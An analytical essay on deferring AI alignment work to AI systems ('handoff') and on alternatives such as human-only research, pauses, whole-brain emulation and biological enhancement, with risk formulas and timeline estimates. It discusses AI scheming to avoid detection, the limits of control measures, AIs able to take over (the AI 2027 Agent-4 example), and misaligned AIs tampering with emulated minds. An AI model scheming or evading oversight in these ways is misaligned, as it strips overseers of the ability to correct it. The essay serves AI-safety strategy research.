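# What never deferring to AI on alignment would consist of, and how the choice of alternative changes the risk

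## What deferring to AI means and what a fair comparison needs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what the people responsible for it intend, including on tasks whose results are hard to check. People still direct this work, and AI systems do a growing part of it. Under several plans for advanced AI, developers would at some point stop checking and let the AI systems run the research, design and align their own successors, and decide how to handle rivals and other dangers. Writers on the subject call this step deferring to AI, or handoff.

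Deferring to AI could go very badly, because if the AIs turn out to have aims of their own, nobody will be in a position to stop them. People who recommend it mostly argue that the other options are worse, so their argument depends heavily on what those options are. "Not deferring" can mean a pause of several decades under an international agreement, or a single company dropping out of a race that continues without it. Whether deferring looks reckless or prudent can depend on which of these it is compared with.

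An AI schemes when it pursues hidden goals and behaves well to avoid detection. Scheming is hard to test for because a schemer waiting for its chance gets the same good test results as an honest system. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft safety plan for AI companies, ranks scheming as the lowest level of alignment. The higher levels are, in order, milder kinds of faking, an AI that wants to carry out its tasks as intended, and robust corrigibility. A corrigible AI follows the orders of a designated group of people, tells them the truth and does not interfere with their power to change its instructions.

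Control means safety measures, such as containment and monitoring, that are meant to work even if the AI is scheming. Their designers assume the worst about the AI's intentions and ask whether it could still do serious damage. Past some level of capability, either the measures stop working or the burden of applying them outweighs the value of the AI's work.

Lead time is how long a developer could pause before its nearest rival caught up. The draft plan just mentioned assumes a lead of one to twelve months. Outside risk is the risk of catastrophe from any source other than the AI in question: a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile state, a terrorist with a new pathogen, or a war. A developer with a short lead and a careless rival faces a large outside risk soon, and most arguments for deferring start from that situation.

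### Full, partial and task-by-task deference

Most of the later discussion uses the definition that Greenblatt and Stastny gave in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), written for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe deferring as having AIs do "virtually all of the work to develop more capable and aligned successor AIs", and also manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions.

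On their account, developers fully defer to an AI when they no longer have control, so a badly misaligned AI would leave them in trouble, and when they use and trust the AI for everything. Deference is partial when either condition holds only to some extent. A company might keep a weak form of control that would catch some kinds of misbehaviour, defer to the AIs in a few fields where their work is hard to check, and have people do the work in the other fields. If the AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, for example, people could keep choosing the strategy until later AIs were good enough at it. A company can also defer task by task, accepting the AI's output on some tasks without checking it while keeping control on the others. Greenblatt and Stastny expect task-by-task deference to matter well before anyone defers in full.

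Humans keep some authority when they defer to AIs in their sense. They want the AIs to stay corrigible to some group of people, perhaps part of the United States government, and they want people to keep making the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how the Earth should be governed. They also allow that people might keep making the highest-level strategic decisions, with advice from the AIs, but they doubt this would make deferring notably safer. Someone who bases decisions on research that only the AIs understand is still relying on the AIs.

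For deferring to go well, the AIs must not be scheming, and they must also be good at work that nobody can check, such as judging whether a successor is safe to build. An honest AI can still fail at the second. Greenblatt and Stastny think that on the default path, somewhat more of the danger comes from AIs that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from schemers, while for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining danger comes from scheming. They hope that AIs which start out good enough will improve their own alignment and judgment, and then those of their successors, so that the first generation need not be perfect. They put the chance that the AIs manage the risks at over 90 per cent, given a good start and perhaps a month of lead time, but add a question mark after the figure. This estimate assumes the good start, so it is not the overall chance that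 deferring goes well.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny's definition of deferring combines two things that can occur separately, which Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). In a trust handoff, AI systems could cause catastrophic harm if they chose to, so people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if a person formally approves them.

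His small example of a trust handoff is a programmer who lets Anthropic's Claude write most of a codebase. Tests indicate that Claude could plant security holes the programmer would miss, but the programmer assumes it won't. His large example comes from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group he writes for. In that story, by September 2027 a company is running thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 across its datacentres. Agent-4 is superhuman at coding and hacking, has helped build the security that surrounds it, and is responsible for designing and aligning its successor. It appears loyal, but if it isn't, it could quite plausibly end up controlling the whole world.

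A small decision handoff happens when the same programmer stops choosing things like file structures, states a goal, and accepts whatever the system proposes unless it looks insane within two seconds. In the large one, set in July 2028 of the scenario, a population of superintelligent AIs obeys a human Oversight Committee, as instructed. The AIs have also negotiated and implemented a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart. The committee did not object, because it had learned that every past objection ended with the AIs patiently explaining why it was wrong. Kokotajlo's test for such cases is whose mind an outsider would study to predict what happens next. If a child king trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom, the king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the Vizier.

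A person can accept one of these and refuse the other. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The board may be sure that a candidate would never lie, scheme against board members or resist dismissal, and still reject the candidate over a different attitude to risk. The equivalent for AI is to accept a trust handoff but refuse a decision handoff. The AIs could take over, but people are confident that they won't and keep making the decisions. One ending of *AI 2027* includes a long period like this. Even in the ending where the AIs do take over, human chief executives and politicians go on arguing and giving orders for months after the point of no return, and the AIs obey.

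In the opposite combination, AIs make all the important decisions but are monitored so well that they could not seize power if they tried. Kokotajlo calls this hard to imagine, though he lists it among the things an ideal world might do, with AIs monitoring one another. One commenter on his post raised the case of a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI. That president has come close to handing over the decisions themselves.

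So a promise never to defer is ambiguous even before anyone names an alternative. Someone who insists on a human in the loop has refused a decision handoff, at least on paper, but may still accept AIs having enough power to take over. Kokotajlo says he wants separate terms for the two kinds of handoff partly because people told that their plan hands off as soon as possible reply that humans will still make all the important decisions, which doesn't address whether the AIs could take over. Greenblatt, in the comments, equated the deferring he had written about with a decision handoff of nearly 100 per cent, at least over safety at an AI company. Full deference also gives up control, so a developer who defers fully hands over trust as well as decisions. From here on, "deferring" means full deference unless the text names one kind.

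### Can anyone say when trust has been handed off?

Commenting on Kokotajlo's post in *Words of What Could Be*, Onni objects that both kinds of handoff are slippery concepts. Kokotajlo writes that they are spectra, and that he treats them as binary for ease of communication. Onni thinks this simplification is harmful. The post presents a system in which many AIs from many companies watch one another as a way to avoid a trust handoff, but it also puts a very similar system at the far end of the trust-handoff scale, on the reasoning that the AIs could still win if they all colluded. Someone could then defend the modest claim that an automated economy leaves AIs collectively able to take over, and treat it as support for the much stronger claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable.

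Onni compares handing off trust to AI with the relationship between shareholders and workers. If all company and government employees acted together, they could expropriate the shareholders. Yet few people would say that shareholders have handed off trust to the working class, and nobody could name the day they did it. Onni doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust, and notes that unless someone states what would count, a prediction that it will happen by a certain date can't turn out wrong. Onni suggests instead describing how much oversight exists, how well designed the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones.

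Kokotajlo liked the comparison with the working class and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He asked for better ones but denied that the concepts are untestable. In a separate exchange, Greenblatt suggested that handing off trust amounts to giving up on control. Kokotajlo answered that a company could give up on control today, by making no effort at it, without having handed off trust, because its AIs are not yet able to take over. Whether a company has handed off trust therefore depends on its AIs' capabilities as well as its safeguards.

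The objection seems right about dates, and Greenblatt's planning work supports it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports an expectation that companies will mostly not hand off deliberately, but will scale past the relevant thresholds and lose track of developments that have become too fast for people to follow. The roadmap favors a crisp, planned handoff on the grounds that drifting into one is more dangerous. If drift is likely, a company could sincerely describe its policy as never deferring while deferring in practice. A comparison of courses of action should therefore describe each by which systems it allows to do which tasks, with what access, and who checks them. People can then agree on how risky an arrangement is even if they disagree over whether it counts as a trust handoff.

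### Turning "not deferring" into a baseline

Kokotajlo's first approximation was that people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt disagreed in the comments, arguing that handing off trust could well be a good idea even while there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo replied, half joking, with a call to hold the line and not make this sound normal, then admitted that they differed little in substance, since he had acknowledged the same possibility. Redwood Research's essay makes the general point that when to defer depends on the alternatives as well as on how likely deferring is to go well. With little enough time left, it could make sense to defer as a last resort to AIs that are probably scheming.

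An argument of that form is only as good as its description of the baseline, the course of action it compares with deferring. Seven questions are enough to specify a baseline.

1. Who refrains? It might be one company, all the leading companies, one government, or every government able to build advanced AI. A company that refrains alone leaves the frontier to whoever comes next, and Greenblatt and Stastny think a developer may reasonably judge that the next one would do strictly worse.

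2. What do they refuse? They may refuse to give AIs the power to take over, or to let AIs make the decisions, or both. They may refuse on every task or only on alignment research and the design of successors.

3. What capability do they allow? They could freeze AI at its present level, stop where an AI would be just capable enough to take over safety research if it were aligned, or go on to the most capable AI that control can hold. The further they go, the more useful work they get and the more depends on control holding.

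4. What do rivals do in the meantime? Rivals may race on, slow down under a verified agreement, or suffer sabotage. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a plan with no strong international agreement in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year, coordinates with willing projects and sabotages the unwilling.

5. Who does the alignment work? People could do it alone, or with AI assistants whose output they check. A more exotic answer is emulated human brains running at computer speed. Greenblatt's very low-confidence guess is that these would take three to five years to develop, given powerful AIs and an enormous, well-funded effort.

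6. How long does it last? In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that its writers offer as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other proposals run for months, or have no end date at all.

7. How does it end? An arrangement may collapse, or it may end in an orderly way, because the alignment problem has a solution or because people have decided to defer after all.

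People too often skip the last question, which is how the alternative ends. For most of its length, *AI 2040* describes an alternative to deferring, but one of its writers told a reader that by the end people should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* says a responsible developer might aim for safely automated scaling, a long coordinated pause, or self-destruction, meaning that the developer takes itself out of the race. Only the first is a form of deferring, but the other two leave the ending open, because a pause has to end somehow and a developer that leaves the race leaves the outcome to others.

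What people allow during the arrangement also affects what happens when it ends. A reader of *AI 2040* objected to a variant called plan S, which freezes AI capabilities but lets chip factories expand. The reader argued that if the deal broke down after several more decades of chips getting cheaper, progress would be much faster. On that view, the plan could leave the world worse off than before.

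A plan to defer to AI also needs to specify how the deferring ends. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* treats it as fairly likely that AIs will later hand decisions back to people, and concludes that people should not dismantle their institutions in the meantime. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because reviewing someone else's proposals does not exercise the ability to produce them, so human competence could decline unnoticed while everything was going well. If so, deferring for a while is riskier than it looks, because people could lose the ability to take decisions back.

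A baseline that answers all seven questions might run as follows. One company with a six-month lead stops raising the general capability of its AIs, keeps them under control, and has its researchers check all their alignment work. Its rivals do not pause. After five months, the company either trusts its AIs enough to defer to them or lets itself be overtaken. People who disagree about the risk in that arrangement will be estimating the same thing. By contrast, Forethought, a research organisation, uses the phrase "the default trajectory without handoff" in an argument for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs. By itself, the phrase rules out handoff but leaves most of the seven questions open.

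### The formula for added risk

Write R for the probability of catastrophe under a course of action. The added risk of deferring is then

Added risk = R(defer) − R(baseline)

with both terms judged in the same world. The result is in percentage points and can be negative, in which case deferring is the safer of the two, however frightening it is taken alone. Where it is zero, a decision-maker who cares only about avoiding catastrophe has reached what Greenblatt and Stastny call the indifference point. They warn that this point may itself become extremely risky as time runs out.

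Each R has to include every route to catastrophe. R(defer) includes the risk that the AIs turn out to be schemers, that honest AIs make a fatal error, and that an outside catastrophe strikes before the AIs can prevent it. Both terms must use the same definition of catastrophe and run to the same date. Counting thirty years of pandemics and wars against a long pause but none against deferring biases the comparison in favour of deferring.

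For a baseline that lasts T years, a simple model is

R(baseline) = 1 − (1 − b)^T × (1 − [c × r1 + (1 − c) × r2])

where

- T is the number of years the arrangement is meant to last;
- b is the yearly outside risk, the probability in any one year of a catastrophe from a source other than the AIs the decision-maker runs;
- c is the probability that the arrangement collapses, for example because a signatory cheats, a board replaces the chief executive who agreed to it, or control over the AIs fails;
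- r1 is the probability of catastrophe after a collapse;
- r2 is the probability of catastrophe after an orderly end.

The expression in square brackets is the average risk at the end: with probability c the arrangement collapses and the risk is r1, and with probability 1 − c it ends in an orderly way and the risk is r2. One minus that average is the chance that the ending goes well. The chance of getting through one year of waiting without catastrophe is 1 − b, so if the years are alike and independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − b)^T. Multiplying these two chances gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe at both stages, and R is one minus that product.

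The model applies b for all T years, even when the arrangement collapses early. If a ten-year pause breaks down in its second year, the formula still counts ten years of outside risk before applying r1. If r1 already includes the outside dangers that follow a collapse, some of them are counted twice. This error makes the baseline look riskier than it is, and deferring look better by comparison. The error is at most c × (1 − r1) × [(1 − b) − (1 − b)^T], its size if every collapse came in the first year. For a ten-year arrangement with b at 1 per cent and both c and r1 at one half, that is about two percentage points. Giving each year its own chance of collapse and adding up the cases would be more precise.

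A second assumption is that b is the same every year. This is acceptable for pandemics and wars, but it fits badly when the main outside danger is a rival that will overtake in eight months, because the risk is then low before that date and high after it. The fix is to estimate the chance of survival for each period separately and multiply the results.

The symbols also depend on one another. A longer arrangement gives researchers more time, which ought to bring r2 down, but it also has more time to collapse, which pushes c up. An extra year lowers the total risk only if it raises the chance of a good ending by a larger proportion than the outside risk takes away. With b at 1 per cent, the year has to raise that chance by slightly more than a hundredth of its current value. It would easily do so if researchers were still making real progress on alignment, but not if they were stuck. On the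 related question of when to defer, Greenblatt and Stastny ask whether further months of human work would improve the prospects more than giving the AIs those months would.

The formula also shows that never deferring isn't a safe default. For any b above zero, (1 − b)^T approaches zero as T grows. At a tenth of a per cent a year, it falls to one half after roughly seven centuries. One of Kokotajlo's commenters was more pessimistic, guessing that a few hundred more years of human history without superintelligence would probably end in an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the use of some other superweapon. But the same risk compounds after deferring, unless the AIs reduce b. Much of the long-run case for deferring therefore depends on the claim that capable, aligned AIs would make every other kind of disaster less likely, and that claim needs its own defence.

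Added risk counts only catastrophe. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that deferring earlier would presumably save people who would otherwise die of old age and disease. Someone who gives that great weight might defer even if it made catastrophe more likely. Concern about losing human self-government might lead someone else to refuse even if deferring lowered the risk.

### Changing the baseline and changing the world

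The added risk can change in two ways, and arguments about deferring often confuse them. One is to change the baseline. For example, a company with a three-month lead over a reckless rival faces some fixed risk, R(defer), if it defers now. Deferring may look good compared with stopping and being overtaken, but foolish compared with spending two of the three months testing the AIs and then deferring. R(defer) is the same in both comparisons, because nothing about the company, its AIs or its rival has changed.

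The other operation is to change the assumed circumstances, for example by supposing that the company has a three-year lead or that its rival has signed a treaty. This does change R(defer), because the developers have longer to look for scheming before they defer, and the AIs have longer afterwards to deal with the problems that remain. Greenblatt and Stastny want most of the lead time to go to the work before deferring and some of it to the AIs, so a longer lead gives more time to both.

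In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the estimated risk of an AI takeover is 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. The plans differ in how much political will exists and how much time it provides. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years. Under Plan B the United States government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small internal team with limited computing power, and under Plan E almost nobody tries to reduce the risk. These figures come from an AI-generated abstract of the piece.

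The 68-point gap between those two figures mostly reflects the value of time and cooperation, which would also make deferring safer, rather than the added risk of deferring. Comparing deferring in a race with a ten-year pause among cooperating powers changes both the circumstances and the course of action, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to each. The fair comparisons are between deferring and pausing when the powers cooperate, and between deferring and whatever else a company could actually do when it is racing.

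Whether something belongs to the world or to the baseline depends on who is choosing. A single company must take the presence or absence of an international treaty as given, so for it the treaty is part of the world. For the governments that could sign it, the treaty is an option and belongs in the baseline. The first question to settle is therefore who refrains, because that determines which alternatives are available.

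Even then, the line is not perfectly sharp. A company that stops in public sends governments and competitors a costly signal that it thinks the danger is real, which may make a treaty slightly more likely. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge a similar circularity, since the indifference point depends partly on how likely the developers are to persuade others to act differently. An estimate of R(baseline) has to include the chance of such effects without treating them as certain. A company that assumes its own restraint will produce a treaty is again comparing two different worlds.

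## Alignment research done at human speed

The simplest alternative to deferring is for people to do the alignment research themselves. They choose the research questions, interpret the experiments, judge whether methods worked and decide when a more capable system is safe to build. They may use AI as they would any other software, but not to make these decisions. This approach is stricter than it needs to be to avoid deferring, since a company could have AIs do most of the research without deferring to them, as long as people really checked the work.

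Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this the "humans-only path". In a 2025 essay he compared it with building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one isn't yet deferring, because people might still supervise it. Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment is by asking how hard the humans-only path is, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would itself qualify as an alignment MVP, so the MVP can't be harder to build. Anyone able to finish the humans-only path could therefore build the MVP first and have its help with the rest. If people can build the MVP but can't align a superintelligence unaided, only the MVP route works.

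This argument compares what the two paths can achieve and leaves open which is safer. To get an alignment MVP, a developer has to run AIs capable of expert research, possibly before knowing whether they are schemers. Carlsmith thinks much of the resistance to automation comes from the risk of relying on badly aligned AI labour. He also grants that with extreme restraint on AI capabilities, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would plausibly be human. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and this is harder to get for an AI. But human work isn't always good, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is. Carlsmith's main objection to the humans-only path is that it is too slow.

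### Carlsmith's four alternatives to automation

Carlsmith names four ways the problem might get solved without automated research. He thinks it unwise to bank on any of them.

Humans could solve alignment without deferring to AI if the problem turns out to be easy enough to solve quickly with a small amount of human work. They could also succeed if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, which would give researchers decades without anyone having to delay it. Both could happen together. His objection is that nobody can count on either or do much to bring it about. When comparing added risk, they are facts about the world, not courses of action. If alignment is easy, deferring is also safer, because the AIs that people defer to are easier to align. Someone who supports the humans-only path because alignment may be easy therefore has to make the same assumption when judging the risk of deferring.

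People could choose either of the other two alternatives. In the first, governments hold back AI development worldwide for long enough that ordinary researchers can finish the work or enhanced people can take it over. The most extreme version is to give up superintelligence permanently. A long enough pause removes the time pressure, but Carlsmith doubts that governments can achieve very much restraint. The second is to use AI to quickly develop whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular human mind on a computer. It is the only kind of enhanced human labour he knows of that escapes biology's limits on speed and copying, so it might need a shorter pause. He still expects most versions to need significant restraint.

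### How long the research would take

The number of calendar years depends on how much work the problem needs and how many people do it. The best available headcount is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author built the technical estimate from a spreadsheet of known organisations and agreed to add some missing ones that a reader named. In an earlier discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author suspected that academic research had grown faster than the organisations and that the true number could be much higher. But technical AI safety covers more than alignment, so some of the 600 work on other problems.

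Nobody has a well-founded figure for the amount of work. Aligning a superintelligence has no precedent to measure against, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It is more useful to see what different guesses imply. Write W for the research-years needed and N for the number of researchers. If the work divides perfectly, the time is T = W / N. If the field keeps growing at a steady rate, then

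T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × W / N)

where N is the number of researchers at the start and g is the growth rate. A doubling every three years, which is what the technical headcount did between 2022 and 2025, gives g of about 0.23.

| Research-years needed | 600 researchers, no growth | 600 researchers, doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5 years | about 3 years |
| 30,000 | 50 years | about 11 years |
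| 300,000 | 500 years | about 21 years |

If the field grows, the hardest case takes about six times as long as the easiest, rather than a hundred times as long. The last row is optimistic, however, because the formula assumes that all of the roughly 70,000 people in the field by the end would be as productive as the first 600. New researchers need training, mostly from the people already doing the work, and there may not be 70,000 people with the right abilities who want the job.

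### Work that has to be done in order

Both formulas also assume that any piece of the work can start at any time, but much of research depends on earlier results. Suppose a team wants to know whether some training method leaves hidden goals in a model. It trains a model, tests it, and discovers that the test was measuring something else. It then designs a better test and trains again. Ten teams could try ten methods at once, but none could start its second round before seeing the results of its first. Theoretical work has similar delays, because an idea has to be written down, criticised and partly abandoned before anyone can build on what is left.

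Let L be the length in years of the longest chain of steps in which each waits for the one before. However many people join, the research takes at least L years. A reasonable approximation to the total, for a field of constant size, is

T = L + (W − L) / N

If the work takes 30,000 research-years and has a chain, L, of 15 years, 600 researchers would need about 65 years, 6,000 would need 20, and 60,000 would need 15.5. The first tenfold expansion saves 45 years and the second saves 4.5. The workload and the 15 years are both assumptions, but L is certainly above zero, and hiring more researchers does not reduce it. With a 15-year chain, the 11 years in the table would become at least 15.

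A late surge of money and political will would mostly add researchers. If the chain of steps that must be done in order (L) is long, the same effort is worth more when it comes early, because adding researchers later does little to make up for starting the chain late.

### What happens to AI in the meantime

Human research can't be a complete alternative to deferring, because it doesn't settle what AI developers do in the meantime. If capabilities keep advancing, the research is likely to come too late. A field of 600 researchers that doubles every three years does about 2,600 research-years of work in the first three. If dangerous systems arrive at the end of that time, the easiest case in the table is nearly finished and the other two have barely begun. AI systems are also likely to speed up work on AI capabilities. Carlsmith says the scariest scenarios are those where AI massively speeds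 up capabilities work while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. He regards this as a recipe for disaster unless the problem needs only a little labour.

If capabilities are frozen instead, most of the risk depends on how well the freeze holds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the outside risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and that the risk when the freeze ends is 10 per cent if it ends in an orderly way after the research is finished and 50 per cent if it collapses first. With a freeze that never collapses, R(baseline) is about 11 per cent for an 11-year programme and 14 per cent for a 50-year one. If the freeze instead has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year and nothing else changes, the totals rise to about 22 per cent and 44 per cent.

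In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because governments can monitor computing hardware much more easily than they can detect research on better algorithms. A few years is enough for the top row of the table but too short for the others, even with rapid growth. Carlsmith concludes that the extra time should go mostly to alignment research by AI systems. Relying on human research instead would require the problem to be easier than the middle row assumes or the freeze to last longer than Carlsmith expects.

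Carlsmith also estimates how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. He puts the annual chance that something other than AI ends or permanently cripples civilisation at about 0.1 per cent, and the average person's annual chance of dying at about 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, the reduction must be between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks research would easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His judgment covers research in general, including research by AIs. Human researchers working alone would make less progress each year, so their work would stop justifying further delay sooner, unless AI research turned out to be unreliable.

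A freeze also limits what researchers can study. They can examine existing models for as long as they like, but if more capable systems fail in new ways, nobody will see those failures until someone builds such a system. When the freeze ends, people will still have to judge the next system and each one after it, which is why Carlsmith prefers restraint at every level of capability to a single long pause.

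### Copying a human mind

Whole-brain emulation appeals to people who don't trust AI to do alignment research but think humans are too slow. Emulated scientists could run faster than biological ones, and there could be thousands of copies. Hiring more people reduces only (W − L)/N, the time spent on work that can be done in parallel, whereas faster minds also reduce L, the chain of steps that must be done in order. If the whole 15-year chain consisted of thinking, a tenfold speed-up would cut it to a year and a half. If five of those years were spent waiting for training runs and experiments to finish, it would still take six years.

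Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The difference matters a great deal for alignment research, because the reason to use a copied person is to get that person's judgment on problems they have never seen.

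Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that emulation would take three to five years, assuming a budget that might reach trillions of dollars and perhaps a government using emergency powers to direct industry. In his draft roadmap for AI companies, he considers emulation very hard if the United States secures a lead of one to three years, and almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months. Even on these favourable assumptions, emulation is an option only for someone who already has a fairly long pause.

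Emulating a human brain within three to five years would require a map of its connections, knowledge of how its neurons behave, and a computer able to run the result. Mapping has improved the most. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. At $100 each, the map alone would cost more than $8 trillion, so Greenblatt's figure of trillions is reasonable at current prices. The price may well keep falling, but human neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's, and people still have to correct the software's tracing errors.

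Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a brain simulator at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has. But a simulation can be that large without resembling any particular person's brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain modelling, describes models of a human hemisphere with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. Their long-range connections come from diffusion imaging, a brain scan that shows large bundles of fibres but can't trace individual neurons, so nobody could recover a particular person's memories from these models.

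The hardest part seems to be working out what a mapped brain does. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulations built from the fly connectome, states, "A connectome describes possibility, not sufficiency." *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a map isn't enough. Two synapses that look alike under the microscope can behave differently, because their strength depends on which molecules are present and how they are arranged. The paper proposes training a model to predict a synapse's behaviour from detailed images that include the molecules. Training it requires data from tissue that has been both imaged this way and tested while alive, across hundreds of types of synapse and cell. The paper says no such data sets currently exist. It suggests testing the method first on the retina, and says the programme fails if the method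 doesn't work even there.

Two of the people behind that proposal, Anton Arkhipov and Philip Shiu, also wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, so the two documents aren't wholly independent. But the report's survey of experiments gives the same impression. No method has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and researchers don't know which biological details an emulation has to include. By the report's estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal.

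That last number gives some support to Greenblatt's guess. A field so small has hardly tried, so a massive scale-up could achieve more than its present rate of progress suggests. Carlsmith makes this point himself, though he still thinks high-fidelity human emulation is quite far away. AI labour could design instruments, correct maps and fit models, but it could do less to speed up processes in living tissue. If Kording and colleagues are right that the bottleneck is data from physical experiments and not ideas, then those processes limit how fast much of the work can go. Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend proving the methods on worms, fish and flies before committing large sums to mammals. A crash programme could overlap some of these stages, at the risk of finding out late that an early step was wrong.

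Published forecasts made without such a programme in mind give much longer timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of about a 50 per cent chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064. The research roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a working model built from a primate connectome ten years away and a "functional digital twin" of the human brain twenty years away. An earlier version put a mouse twin at five years and warned that its five-year aims may be too optimistic and its ten- and twenty-year aims too cautious. The roadmap's dates are hopes for a research programme more than predictions, and a functional twin of a human brain need not be a copy of any one person. Three to five years looks like the fast end of what might be possible if nearly everything went well. A plan that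 depends on that timeline should also cover the case where the work takes fifteen years.

### Whether an emulated mind needs trust

Thousands of copies of an emulated person, each running a hundred times faster than everyone else, would do research that nobody else could keep up with. If the copies designed the next generation of AI, the rest of humanity would be relying on them much as it would rely on AIs after a handoff. The copies might also have the means to take power. Carlsmith notes that the standard argument for expecting AIs to seek power, that power is useful for almost any goal, also applies to enhanced humans. He says the same of the worry that small differences in values matter a great deal once someone has enough power.

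There are still reasons to prefer the emulation. If the copying works, it starts with human motives, so nobody has to work out how to train them in. People have long experience judging one another's character, and a project could choose volunteers whose conduct has been on record for decades. But nobody has seen what happens to a decent person after a subjective century of running at high speed among copies of themselves, and when people have suddenly gained enormous power, some have behaved well and others badly.

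People would also need to trust the copying process. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that meeting the definition of an emulation doesn't show that the copy is accurate, so people would need some way to check. A slightly wrong emulation might pass ordinary conversation and skill tests but have different priorities under pressure. A schemer poses the same difficulty, though through deceit and not error. Deceit could also affect emulations, because the fast route has AI systems correct the map and infer the missing parameters. A misaligned AI would have many chances to alter the minds that people meant to trust instead of it. Greenblatt's roadmap suggests making the AIs safe from scheming before using them for human enhancement. On that plan, emulation postpones the need for trustworthy AI labour less than it seems to.

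Emulation therefore changes whom people have to trust. It could well reduce the risk, since an accurate copy of a trustworthy person is probably safer than an AI whose motives are unknown. But someone who objects to deferring to AI because they think no one should hold unchecked power would also object to deferring to a small group of emulations.

### Enhancing people biologically

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve alignment, so they want governments to halt AI development and use the time to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this "pause and enhance". If they are right, the tables and formulas above don't apply, because no number of research-years by unenhanced people would be enough.

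Under their proposal, scientists have to develop the enhancement and create enhanced people, who then have to do the research. Carlsmith expects all this to take more than a decade. If the enhancement works only on embryos, the first of them will take perhaps twenty-five years to become trained researchers, and AI can't make them grow up faster. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but Greenblatt's roadmap treats it as even more speculative than emulation. AI could help with the biology at the start. The enhanced researchers would still think at biological speed and would be few at first, so the sequential part of the work might shrink somewhat but wouldn't disappear.

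Biological enhancement has an advantage over emulation because enhanced people would arrive slowly, live under society's laws and be unable to copy themselves. The rest of humanity would have years to get used to them and notice problems, which makes a dangerous concentration of power less likely. But the freeze would have to last longer, with more chances of collapse.

### "Never", taken literally

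A plan to have people work on alignment for fifteen years and then decide what to do only postpones the decision about whether to defer to AI. To never defer, people would have to make sure that the occasion never arises, and there seem to be only two ways to do that.

People could put a permanent limit on AI capability, low enough that they can always check or contain the systems in use. Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, because losing its main benefits forever could be catastrophic. His more important objection is that the option isn't really available, since efforts at restraint will be too imperfect to last. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a limit can have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. At 3 per cent a year, it is more likely than not to collapse within 23 years. Few international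 agreements have involved such a strong temptation to cheat for so long, and the measures that would make the limit more reliable, such as intrusive surveillance of research, are dangerous too.

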